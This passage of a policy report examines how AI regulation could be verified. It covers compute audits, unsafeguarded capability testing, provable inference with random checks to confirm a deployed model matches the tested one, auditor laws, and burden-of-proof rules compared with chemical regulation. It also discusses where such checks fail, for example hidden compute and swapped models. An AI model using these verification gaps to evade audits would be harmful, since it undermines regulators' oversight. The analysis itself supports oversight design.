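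Dean and Larsen list other weaknesses. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without the executives knowing. A company could move forbidden work to computers outside the audit. "Capabilities" is also hard to define, since much safety research makes models more useful too. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition that deliberately counts too much. They note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities would be simplest but would prevent the company from shifting compute to safety research. Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

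In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must check both that the visible compute went where the company says it did and that the company has no hidden compute. Chip registers and purchase records help with the second check, but even a perfect log of the declared chips doesn't.

A log of computing jobs would be easier to use for a compute threshold than for a cap on capabilities research. The auditor would add up the compute used by the jobs that went into one model and wouldn't have to judge whether each job was safety work. The law would still have to specify whether to count compute used for synthetic data and teacher models.

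Outsiders currently have no official total to check in most cases, because developers treat training compute as a trade secret. Even Sam McCandlish's statement about the Claude models gave no figure for any one of them. The total could still be verified without being made public. A developer could give it to a regulator in confidence, and an auditor could publish only whether it was above the threshold, so competitors would learn very little.

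### What a tester needs

To verify a capability test, an outsider needs the model itself, in a version without safeguards. The evaluator then has to guard that version, because a thief could use it to get help with attacks that the public version's safeguards would block.

Evaluators also need time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's hardened network, so a tester with one day of access would probably have recorded only failures. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research workshop, reports that outside evaluators often lack resources and cannot see much of how developers build their models. One remedy it discusses is confidential auditing, in which software lets auditors examine a model without the developer handing it over.

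The evaluator has to know that the tested model is the one people are using. A developer could submit an early version, or improve the model after the test. Recording a hash of the weights would identify the version tested, but customers who use the model over the internet can't see the weights, so they can't check that they are using the same version.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a provider commit to a particular model and later prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is far too much to prove every response.

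Random checks would cost much less. Requiring a provider to prove one response in a thousand would add 7 to 10 percent to the cost. If a provider secretly used another model for 1 percent of its responses, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching it, as long as the provider couldn't predict which responses the auditor would choose.

Such a proof may not link the released model to the one the evaluators tested. They tested a version without safeguards, so if the developer trained refusals into the released model, the two have different weights and their hashes won't match. The auditor would then need records showing that the developer made one from the other. Customers also receive no responses from a model that a company uses only internally, so someone would have to check its responses inside the company.

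### Building a profession of auditors

California has started to regulate the outsiders who would check AI systems. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on bars anyone unregistered from conducting a "covered AI audit".

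The governor's office called California's new standards for independent AI audits the nation's first, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

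A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure without finding out whether the procedure was any good. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. Carnegie's November report on that law, by Ziosi and others, says California will need to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluating models.

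The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability.

The federal government is moving faster, through a voluntary agreement. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. California's register won't open for up to two more years, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers will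 exist only if Congress passes the bill.

### Easy to check, or worth checking

| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | High once the law says what to count | Lower, because evaluators choose the tasks, tools and effort |
| Intrusiveness | Low for bills and chip-hours, high for training transcripts | High, because the evaluator needs the model without safeguards |
| Cost | Small for a declared run, large for a search for secret ones | Weeks of skilled work for each model, plus new tests as old ones saturate |
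| Resistance to cheating | Good on known chips, poor on hidden ones | Good when a model succeeds, poor when it fails |

The easiest measures to verify tend to be the least relevant. A satellite can find a large data centre, but the operator may use it only to answer customers' questions. Chip-hours are more informative, total training compute is more informative still, and a test of hacking ability comes closest to measuring the danger. Each of these measures requires more access to the developer's secrets than the one before.

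If a model breaks into a test network, a second evaluator with the same model can repeat the run, so the result is both relevant and easy to verify. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder, and proving that a company has no secret training runs is just as hard.

Within its own jurisdiction, a government can demand access to a model, question staff under oath and fine a company that lies. It can therefore base its most important decisions on tests, and use compute to choose which models to test. A computing bill and a training log may be enough evidence for that choice, because a company that reported a false total would risk penalties much larger than the cost of a test.

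Rival states have none of those powers over each other, so an agreement between them has to rely more on chips and compute, as MIRI's draft does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) warns that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. A high threshold would make the agreement easier to check, since Shavit's method takes a hundred times as many inspectors at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26. Even then, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP, won't be enough.

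When a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders can check its capabilities more easily than its training compute, which is the reverse of the usual case. American evaluators can download a Chinese open model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like without asking anyone. They can also count its parameters, but to estimate its training compute they have to take the developer's word for how many tokens it was trained on.

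## Who must prove that a model is or is not dangerous

Tests and audits will often leave a regulator unsure whether a model is dangerous, so the law has to specify which side loses in that case.

A rebuttable presumption is one way to assign the burden of proof. Once someone establishes one fact, the law assumes a second unless there is enough evidence against it. In many countries, for example, courts presume that a person who has been missing for several years is dead, but the presumption ends if the person is found alive. In AI law, the established fact is a model's training compute, and the assumed fact is that the model has dangerous or very advanced capabilities. Compute determines how most models are classified, but a developer that thinks its model is an exception can offer evidence about the model itself.

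The phrase "burden of proof" can refer to three separate rules:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward evidence. A developer that has this burden and submits nothing loses immediately.
- The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker. The side that has it loses if the evidence leaves the question open.
- The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be. Most civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require far more certainty.

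A law can put the burden of producing evidence on one party and the burden of proof on the other. For example, it might require a developer to hand over all its test results, but still require the regulator to show from them that the model is dangerous.

### The presumption in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it has them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the rule, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. For the provider, the company that puts the model on the European market, the procedure has five steps:

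1. Before the main pre-training run, the provider estimates the total training compute. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider keeps monitoring the total.
2. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation.
3. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
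4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before a rejection, the provider can read a draft and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.
5. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end on the day the provider hears. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

A provider that contests the presumption must still meet all its duties while it waits for a decision, including evaluating its model, protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents.

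For a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must act first. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, and the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if new reasons have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The burden can therefore start with the Commission for a model trained with 9 x 10^24 FLOP and with the provider for an equally capable model trained with 1.1 x 10^25.

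The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* shows no change to this procedure. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold separately, but as of April it had not committed to doing so.

The Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rebuttal procedure has therefore had little time to produce a body of decisions.

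### Evidence that can displace the presumption

The guidelines put the burden of producing evidence on the provider, which should submit the model's benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts based on scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises including the number of parameters, the training methods, how the provider selected its data and which tools the model is likely to use. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier task with a model trained on 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP than with one trained on 10^26.

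The Commission doesn't count safeguards when judging whether a model poses systemic risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon but refuses to, the Commission considers that the risk is still there, and treats the refusals as part of how the provider manages it. This is sensible, because users sometimes get round refusals and someone who stole the model could remove them.

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless, which would be much harder, because many leading models' benchmark scores are public and can be used for comparison. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time.

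This creates a gap for older models that remain dangerous. Suppose a model can break into hospital networks, and two years later the leading models are far more capable. The older model is still just as dangerous to a poorly defended hospital, but its provider could argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could try to designate it, but would have to conclude that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of high-impact models. That conclusion might be justifiable for a model with millions of users, but would be harder to justify for one with few.

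*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes the criteria for rebutting the presumption as qualitative and discretionary, and says the Commission has wide discretion to decide which models count as most advanced. So although a provider knows before training that the presumption will apply, it can't be sure what would rebut it.

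Many providers will also have to submit their arguments before training starts, when they have only forecasts, because they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. Article 52 provides for reassessment of models that the Commission has designated, but not of models caught by the presumption. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider might later have excellent test results but no clear right to a second decision. An express right to submit results after training would fix this.

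The guidelines also use compute, less strictly, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model usually counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Evidence of what a model can do can override the compute figure in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is.

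### How courts treat the same words

According to the guidelines, a provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word isn't in Article 52, but it is in a similar rule in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on large online platforms. Courts have already ruled on what it requires there.

The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets three numerical conditions:

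- It had at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

The company can argue that it is an exception. If its arguments are weak, the Commission may reject them without opening a market investigation.

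TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried this in 2023. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, and ByteDance later accepted in court that it met all the thresholds. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments without an investigation. In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court of the European Union accepted that evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it dismissed ByteDance's challenge. The court required arguments showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in question (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*).

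ByteDance appealed, and at the hearing in May it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer told the judges that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

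On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. As Schrepel reports, Biondi said a rebuttal has to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If the company meets that standard, the Commission must open an investigation. The company must also submit all its evidence with the notification. The Court doesn't have to follow this advice.

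Microsoft had more success with its browser, Edge, which met the user threshold. The Commission investigated and concluded in February 2024 that Edge wasn't an important gateway, and it reached the same conclusion about Bing and Microsoft Advertising. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the decision on Edge, arguing that Windows users have to go through Edge to download any other browser. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, reports that the General Court rejected the challenge on September 2. Companies can therefore rebut the presumption in practice, and the courts have upheld the Commission both when it accepted a rebuttal and when it refused one.

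The courts do check the Commission's reasoning, though. In June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger but annulled that of Facebook Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). Just before the Commission's decision, Meta had limited how many items each user could list. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and didn't properly analyse the change. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the ruling had little practical effect because Marketplace had already left the list in April 2025, when it no longer had enough business users. But if courts read the AI Act the same way, the Commission couldn't reject a rebuttal by citing a model's compute while ignoring a recent change to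 the model.

The DMA is an imperfect guide to AI cases. A company that meets the DMA's standard gets an investigation, in which officials gather more evidence before they decide. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such stage, so the Commission is using a standard for opening an investigation to make its final decision. It would be fairer to let a provider with a plausible case have its model tested.

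The number of users also tracks what the DMA is meant to regulate much more closely than compute tracks what the AI Act is meant to regulate. A service with 125 million users is very likely to be an important route to customers, whereas a model trained with 2 x 10^25 FLOP may be mediocre. This is a reason to make the AI presumption easier to rebut. But mistakenly releasing a platform from its duties usually does gradual harm that regulators can later stop, while nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights after a leak.

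### California's abandoned exemption

The June 5, 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), let developers excuse their own models from most of the bill's duties through a "limited duty exemption".

The draft required the developer to have reasonable assurance that its model didn't have a hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and consider what others might add after training. The draft specified that reasonable assurance didn't mean full or practical certainty.

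Before training, the developer could judge a planned model exempt if it would be no more capable overall than either another exempt model or a model outside the law that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then sent the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its decision, and didn't have to wait for approval. The developer of an exempt model avoided duties such as protecting the weights, building a way to shut the model down and writing a safety protocol.

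A developer that made a good-faith error could still comply with the exemption rule if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. But by then the weights could have gone months without the required protection.

Comparing each new model with the last exempt one could also let errors accumulate. Suppose each model was 5 percent more capable than the one before, a difference too small for its developer to notice. After ten comparisons, the newest exempt model would be about 63 percent more capable than the first (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

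This arrangement put the burden of production on the developer, but the developer also decided whether the evidence was persuasive. To convict the developer of perjury, prosecutors would have had to prove that it knew the certificate was false, which is much harder than proving that the model was dangerous.

Legislators removed the exemption before passing the bill in August. A likely reason is that the final bill, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. The developer of a harmless model could reasonably do less under this flexible duty, so it had less need for an exemption. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* attributes the bill's amendments in general to complaints that it would stifle innovation, but that doesn't explain this change well, since an exemption helps developers. The final bill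 also required every covered developer to assess its model before release and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor each year.

### When the government has to prove danger

If a developer challenges an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act at a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce has the burden of justifying the order. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government couldn't avoid this burden by acting through another agency.

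The government can still act before it has met its burden of proof, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer loses business during the 45 days the order lasts, even if the Secretary turns out to be wrong. Under the EU presumption, the provider bears both the cost of waiting and the burden of persuasion.

The FRONTIER Act's arrangement suits an emergency, since officials can act quickly but can't keep a model off the market indefinitely just because its developer has failed to prove it safe.

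### One model under different rules

Suppose a provider trains a model with 2 x 10^25 FLOP. Evaluators spend a few days testing whether the model, run as an agent, can take over a simulated company network. It fails every time, but the evaluators use basic scaffolding and don't fine-tune it. In two runs it gets halfway before using up its token budget.

In the earlier invented example, 7 of the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP were dangerous, or 28 percent. If this hurried test detects only half of all dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, a model that fails to break in still has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous:

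(0.28 x 0.5) / (0.28 x 0.5 + 0.72 x 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The more careful test in the earlier example left only about a 4 percent chance. Courts rarely use such exact percentages, but they make it easier to compare the rules:

| Rule | Nobody tests the model | Hurried test (17% chance of danger) | Careful test (4% chance of danger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show at least a 90% chance that the model is harmless | Duties apply | Duties apply | No duties |
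| Developer must show that the model is probably harmless | Duties apply | No duties | No duties |
| Regulator must show at least a 10% chance that the model is dangerous | No duties | Duties apply | No duties |
| Regulator must show that the model is probably dangerous | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The table assumes that neither side can win with general statistics alone, without evidence about the particular model. Once somebody has tested the model, the standard of proof matters more than who has the burden, because requiring a developer to show a 90 percent chance that the model is harmless gives the same results as requiring a regulator to show a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. But if nobody has tested the model, the side with the burden loses, so that side has a reason to pay for a careful test.

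Under the EU AI Act, the provider would do better to argue that its model is behind the frontier than to rely on the hurried test, which has obvious weaknesses. The leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, fifty times as much as the provider's, but this is weak evidence on its own, since Anthropic has trained some frontier models with less than 10^26. If the model's benchmark scores are also far below the leaders', the Commission could lift the extra duties even though no one has established whether the model can break into a network.

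SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover this model because it is below their thresholds. If their thresholds were 10^25, the developer could excuse itself under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 by certifying that the model was no more capable than an exempt one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's ordinary duties would continue whatever the test result, but the Secretary couldn't use a series of failed attacks to justify an emergency order.

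### Where the burden belongs

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. A developer has the weights, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best performance from the model, while a regulator has to ask for all of them. The developer also has a reason to pay for a better test if its duties stay in place while there is doubt, whereas if doubt removes those duties, the developer benefits from knowing as little as possible. American chemical law long put the burden on regulators, who had to find signs of risk before they could order the tests that would reveal it.

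The main argument against this presumption is that a developer may be unable to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If regulators never accept a negative result, the presumption can't be rebutted, and the developer's duties depend on compute alone. A hostile official could also block a company by remaining unconvinced. Small developers would suffer most, because they can least afford repeated tests. ByteDance made a similar complaint to the Court of Justice, saying that regulators were using the DMA too aggressively against fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty*.

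How much doubt a regulator should tolerate depends on the cost of the duty. Suppose safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model were dangerous. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. In the example, that chance is 17 percent after the hurried test, so the developer should keep the safeguards. If withdrawing the model would prevent the same harm but cost $300 million, the chance would have to be above 60 percent to justify withdrawal, so the developer should not have to withdraw it.

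This supports splitting the burden of proof between developers and the regulator. Developers should always have to produce the evidence, including access to the model. They should also have to persuade the regulator before it lifts safeguards whose drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm. The regulator should bear the burden of persuasion when it wants to withdraw a model or keep it off the market for long.

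People who fear much larger disasters will disagree with the last part. If withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, withdrawal is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.6 percent, and even the careful test leaves that probability at 4 percent. A regulator using that standard would withdraw almost every capable model, including many harmless ones. A short provisional order is a better response to such small probabilities, because it gives evaluators a few weeks to run a better test and costs the developer much less than a permanent ban.

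## What chemical and environmental regulation shows about screening by quantity

Chemical regulators must choose which of tens of thousands of substances to test, and some tests take years. They used quantity to make that choice long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Planning authorities similarly use length, area or capacity to decide which roads, airports and factories need an environmental study.

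### Tonnage bands in Europe

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. It can't sell the substance without registering it, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant of the substance's risks.

The required data depend on the company's yearly tonnage. Under the law's *Article 12*, reproduced by REACH Online, the requirements grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and each band adds tests to those of the bands below. Suppose a company invents a solvent and sells more of it every year:

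| Yearly output | Main tests that the band adds |
|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | Skin and eye irritation, genetic damage in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae, biodegradation |
| 40 tonnes | A 28-day feeding study in rats, a first check for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 300 tonnes | A 90-day study in rats, effects on unborn animals, long-term toxicity to fish |
| 1,500 tonnes | Effects on unborn animals of a second species, a full study of fertility and offspring, sometimes a cancer study |

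At 5 and 40 tonnes, the company runs the tests and submits the results. From 100 tonnes, it must first send the agency a testing proposal and wait for approval, because these studies are expensive and use many animals. REACH Online's *Annex X*, which covers the top band, also requires a timetable. When the solvent reaches a new threshold, the company must immediately tell the agency what further information it needs.

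Companies can often skip a test by arguing that a closely related substance has already passed it, or that nobody will come into contact with theirs. REACH Online's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI* explains that the exact requirements depend on tonnage, use and exposure. Waivers save money and reduce animal testing, but the company writes the justification, and the agency has to check only a sample of registrations. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum sample from 5 to 20 percent.

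Tonnage is a poor guide to how toxic a substance is, so REACH makes an exception at the lowest tonnages. For substances that were already on the market when the law began, companies must submit only limited data between 1 and 10 tonnes, unless the substance meets the criteria in Annex III. A substance meets them if computer models or other evidence indicate that it probably causes cancer, for example, or if it is probably hazardous in some other way and consumers use it widely. Companies must then submit results from the full set of basic tests. *REACH*, a paper from the law's negotiation, describes the aim as making the criteria clear and simple for industry to apply.

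Daniel King's idea of adding benchmark scores to the compute threshold would work much like this exception. The benchmark wouldn't have to predict danger very accurately if all it did was trigger a test.

REACH also counts each manufacturer or importer separately. If ten companies each import 9 tonnes of the same substance, 90 tonnes enter the EU, but all ten stay in the lowest band. A compute threshold has the same weakness when several developers each train a similar model just below it.

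The weakest part of REACH has been the quality of its data. A 2026 document published by the Council of the European Union lists poor compliance of registration dossiers among the gaps that a planned revision of the law was supposed to close. The revision would also have simplified the rules for restricting dangerous substances and dealt with imports that break them.

The Commission announced that revision in 2020 and postponed it several times. Its internal scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She said companies needed legal certainty. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), by the industry group pinfa, reports that the Commission is considering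 smaller changes through committees of member states, without involving the Parliament. Chemical industry associations welcomed the decision, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

Toxicology changes much more slowly than AI, so REACH can still work after six wasted years. The same delay would do far more damage to an AI law that needed a full legislative revision to change its threshold, because Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls a millionfold in six years.

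### The American testing trap

The United States took nearly the opposite approach in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it didn't have to run any particular tests first. If the EPA took no action within 90 days, the company could start production.

For chemicals already on the market, EPA could demand tests only by writing a full regulation, which took years. The agency first had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and much of it reached people or the environment. It also had to show that the existing data weren't good enough.

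The risk route was hard for EPA to use because it required evidence of risk, and the best evidence usually comes from the tests that EPA was trying to order. A company was therefore less likely to face a testing rule if it had never studied its chemical than if it had studied it and found a problem.

EPA could require tests of a chemical based on its tonnage, without knowing anything about its toxicity. A compute threshold has the same advantage, because it lets a regulator require tests of an AI model before anyone has found a sign of danger.

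Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA can now require tests without first finding a risk if it needs the data to review a new chemical, evaluate an existing one or choose which chemicals to evaluate. It can do so by issuing an order, which is much faster than writing a regulation. In most cases, the law requires EPA to begin with screening-level tests and use the results to decide whether to require more. Companies can no longer start making a new chemical just because EPA hasn't objected.

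These powers have led to very little testing recently. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA had projected about 14 test orders a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 but issued no new ones in 2025. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that EPA had still issued none since October 2024. At the projected rate, it would have issued more than 20 in that time. EPA may order tests on some of five high-priority chemicals, but probably not until companies submit their existing studies, and they now have until 2027 to do so.

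*EPA OIG's Oversight Plan for FY 2027* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA's inspector general plans to examine the priority testing list under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). An AI agency could easily end up in the same position, with the power to test any model above a threshold but without the staff or political backing to test many.

### Small quantities that add up

TSCA also lets a company that plans to make no more than 10 tonnes of a new chemical a year apply for a low-volume exemption, which replaces the full review with a shorter one. The company could formerly begin production when the review period ended unless EPA had objected. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) now requires the company to wait for EPA's approval.

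The same rule barred companies from using the exemption for PFAS, however little they make. These chemicals, often called "forever chemicals", break down extremely slowly. EPA had previously granted exemptions to some PFAS, according to AIHA's *EPA Finalizes Process for Reviewing New Chemicals* (2024). The rule also excludes certain other chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things.

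A yearly limit suits a chemical that breaks down. If a factory releases 9 tonnes of a substance a year, and half of what is in the environment breaks down each year, the total never exceeds 18 tonnes. If none of it breaks down, 180 tonnes will have built up after 20 years, even though the factory never exceeded its yearly limit.

Open-weight AI models resemble PFAS in this respect, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A model slightly below the compute threshold may deserve a test before release if its weights will be public, while a similar model that the developer can switch off may not. The Biden order also made an exception for a dangerous class when it set a lower threshold for biological models.

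### A two-tier programme that stalled

In 1996 Congress told EPA to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. Chemicals that interfere with hormones can harm fertility and the development of unborn children. EPA responded with the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program, which has two tiers of tests.

Tier 1 is meant to find out whether a chemical can interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid system. Tier 2 measures whether that interaction does any harm, and at what dose. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) explains that Tier 1 was intended to avoid running the longer and more expensive Tier 2 tests on harmless chemicals. A negative result in Tier 2 overrides a positive one in Tier 1.

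On paper this is an excellent two-stage regime. In practice it went like this:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1998 | EPA set up the programme |
| October 2009 to February 2010 | EPA ordered Tier 1 tests for 67 chemicals; companies later withdrew 15 of them |
| June 2013 | EPA published a second list, of 109 chemicals, more than two and a half years late |
| June 2015 | EPA released Tier 1 results for the remaining 52 chemicals and recommended Tier 2 tests for 18 |
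| Early 2021 | EPA had ordered Tier 2 human-health tests for two pesticides, but no Tier 2 wildlife tests and nothing for the second list |
| Late 2024 | EPA demanded data on 24 high-priority pesticides |

The screen was useful because it cleared about two thirds of the chemicals, but EPA needed almost six years to put 52 chemicals through Tier 1. At that rate, screening the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020 would take more than 140 years.

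Part of the problem was that Tier 1 required 11 separate tests, six of them on living animals. EPA has since adopted computer models that can replace four of the 11 tests, and by 2023 it had run more than 1,800 chemicals through them. A compute count takes a few minutes, so an AI regime shouldn't be delayed at the screening stage. The queue would form at the capability tests.

The EPA Office of Inspector General blamed management as well as science for the slow progress of endocrine disruptor screening. Its 2011 report, *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls*, found that EPA hadn't determined whether any chemical was a potential endocrine disruptor, 14 years after the law passed. Its 2021 report, *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides*, found that the programme had a budget of $7.5 million and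 about four full-time staff. One employee said that previous leaders had told staff to act as if the programme had lost its funding, although Congress was still funding it.

The inspectors also found that EPA had changed its method after seeing the results. EPA had published its criteria for reading Tier 1 data in 2011, partly to avoid any appearance of bias, and it used them in 2015. Its leaders then had the data re-evaluated with a new method that hadn't gone through public or scientific review. The draft concluded that no wildlife tests were necessary.

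EPA applied the new method only to the 17 pesticides it had recommended for Tier 2 wildlife tests, and not to the other 35. Rechecking only the flagged chemicals can remove false positives, but it can't find false negatives. AI regulators should set the pass mark for a capability test before the results arrive. If they later adopt a better test, they should also use it on some of the models that passed the old one.

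Meanwhile, the programme did nothing to restrict the 18 flagged pesticides. A positive Tier 1 result led only to a recommendation for another test, so manufacturers benefited from every year of delay. The EU's AI Act handles delay better, because a developer that contests the compute presumption must still meet its duties until the Commission decides.

Despite the programme's failure, people had some protection from EPA's ordinary pesticide reviews. Through these reviews, EPA regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of hormone effects between 1999 and 2009. Since the late 1990s it has also required new conventional pesticides to undergo an updated animal reproduction study, the same one that Tier 2 would have used for estrogen and androgen. EPA therefore already had the results of the deciding test for many pesticides, but it rarely explained what they meant for hormone effects.

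EPA's 2023 plan corrects this by using existing Tier 2 data first and skipping Tier 1 where the data are good enough. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) broadly supported the narrower plan, because choosing chemicals, demanding data and reviewing the results had overwhelmed EPA's resources. The largest AI developers already run capability tests under their own policies, so regulators could similarly save work by asking for those results before ordering new tests.

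Progress since then has been slow. EPA settled a lawsuit over the programme in December 2024, shortly after sending out the 24 data demands (EPA, 2025). Companies can answer a demand with new data, existing data or a request for a waiver. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists more than 200 lower-priority pesticides, only one of which had received a demand by March 31, 2026.

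The inspectors' most useful suggestion was that EPA consider requiring Tier 1 data in every application to register a new pesticide. A company can't sell a pesticide without registration, so it would have a strong reason to finish the tests quickly. At the time, EPA had to pursue companies for the data when they were already selling their products.

### Projects too small to assess

EU law on environmental impact assessment has used thresholds since 1985. An assessment is a study of a project's likely effects on people and the environment, including wildlife, water and air. Authorities must consider it before they give permission. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a digest of court rulings, describes how the law sorts projects into two lists.

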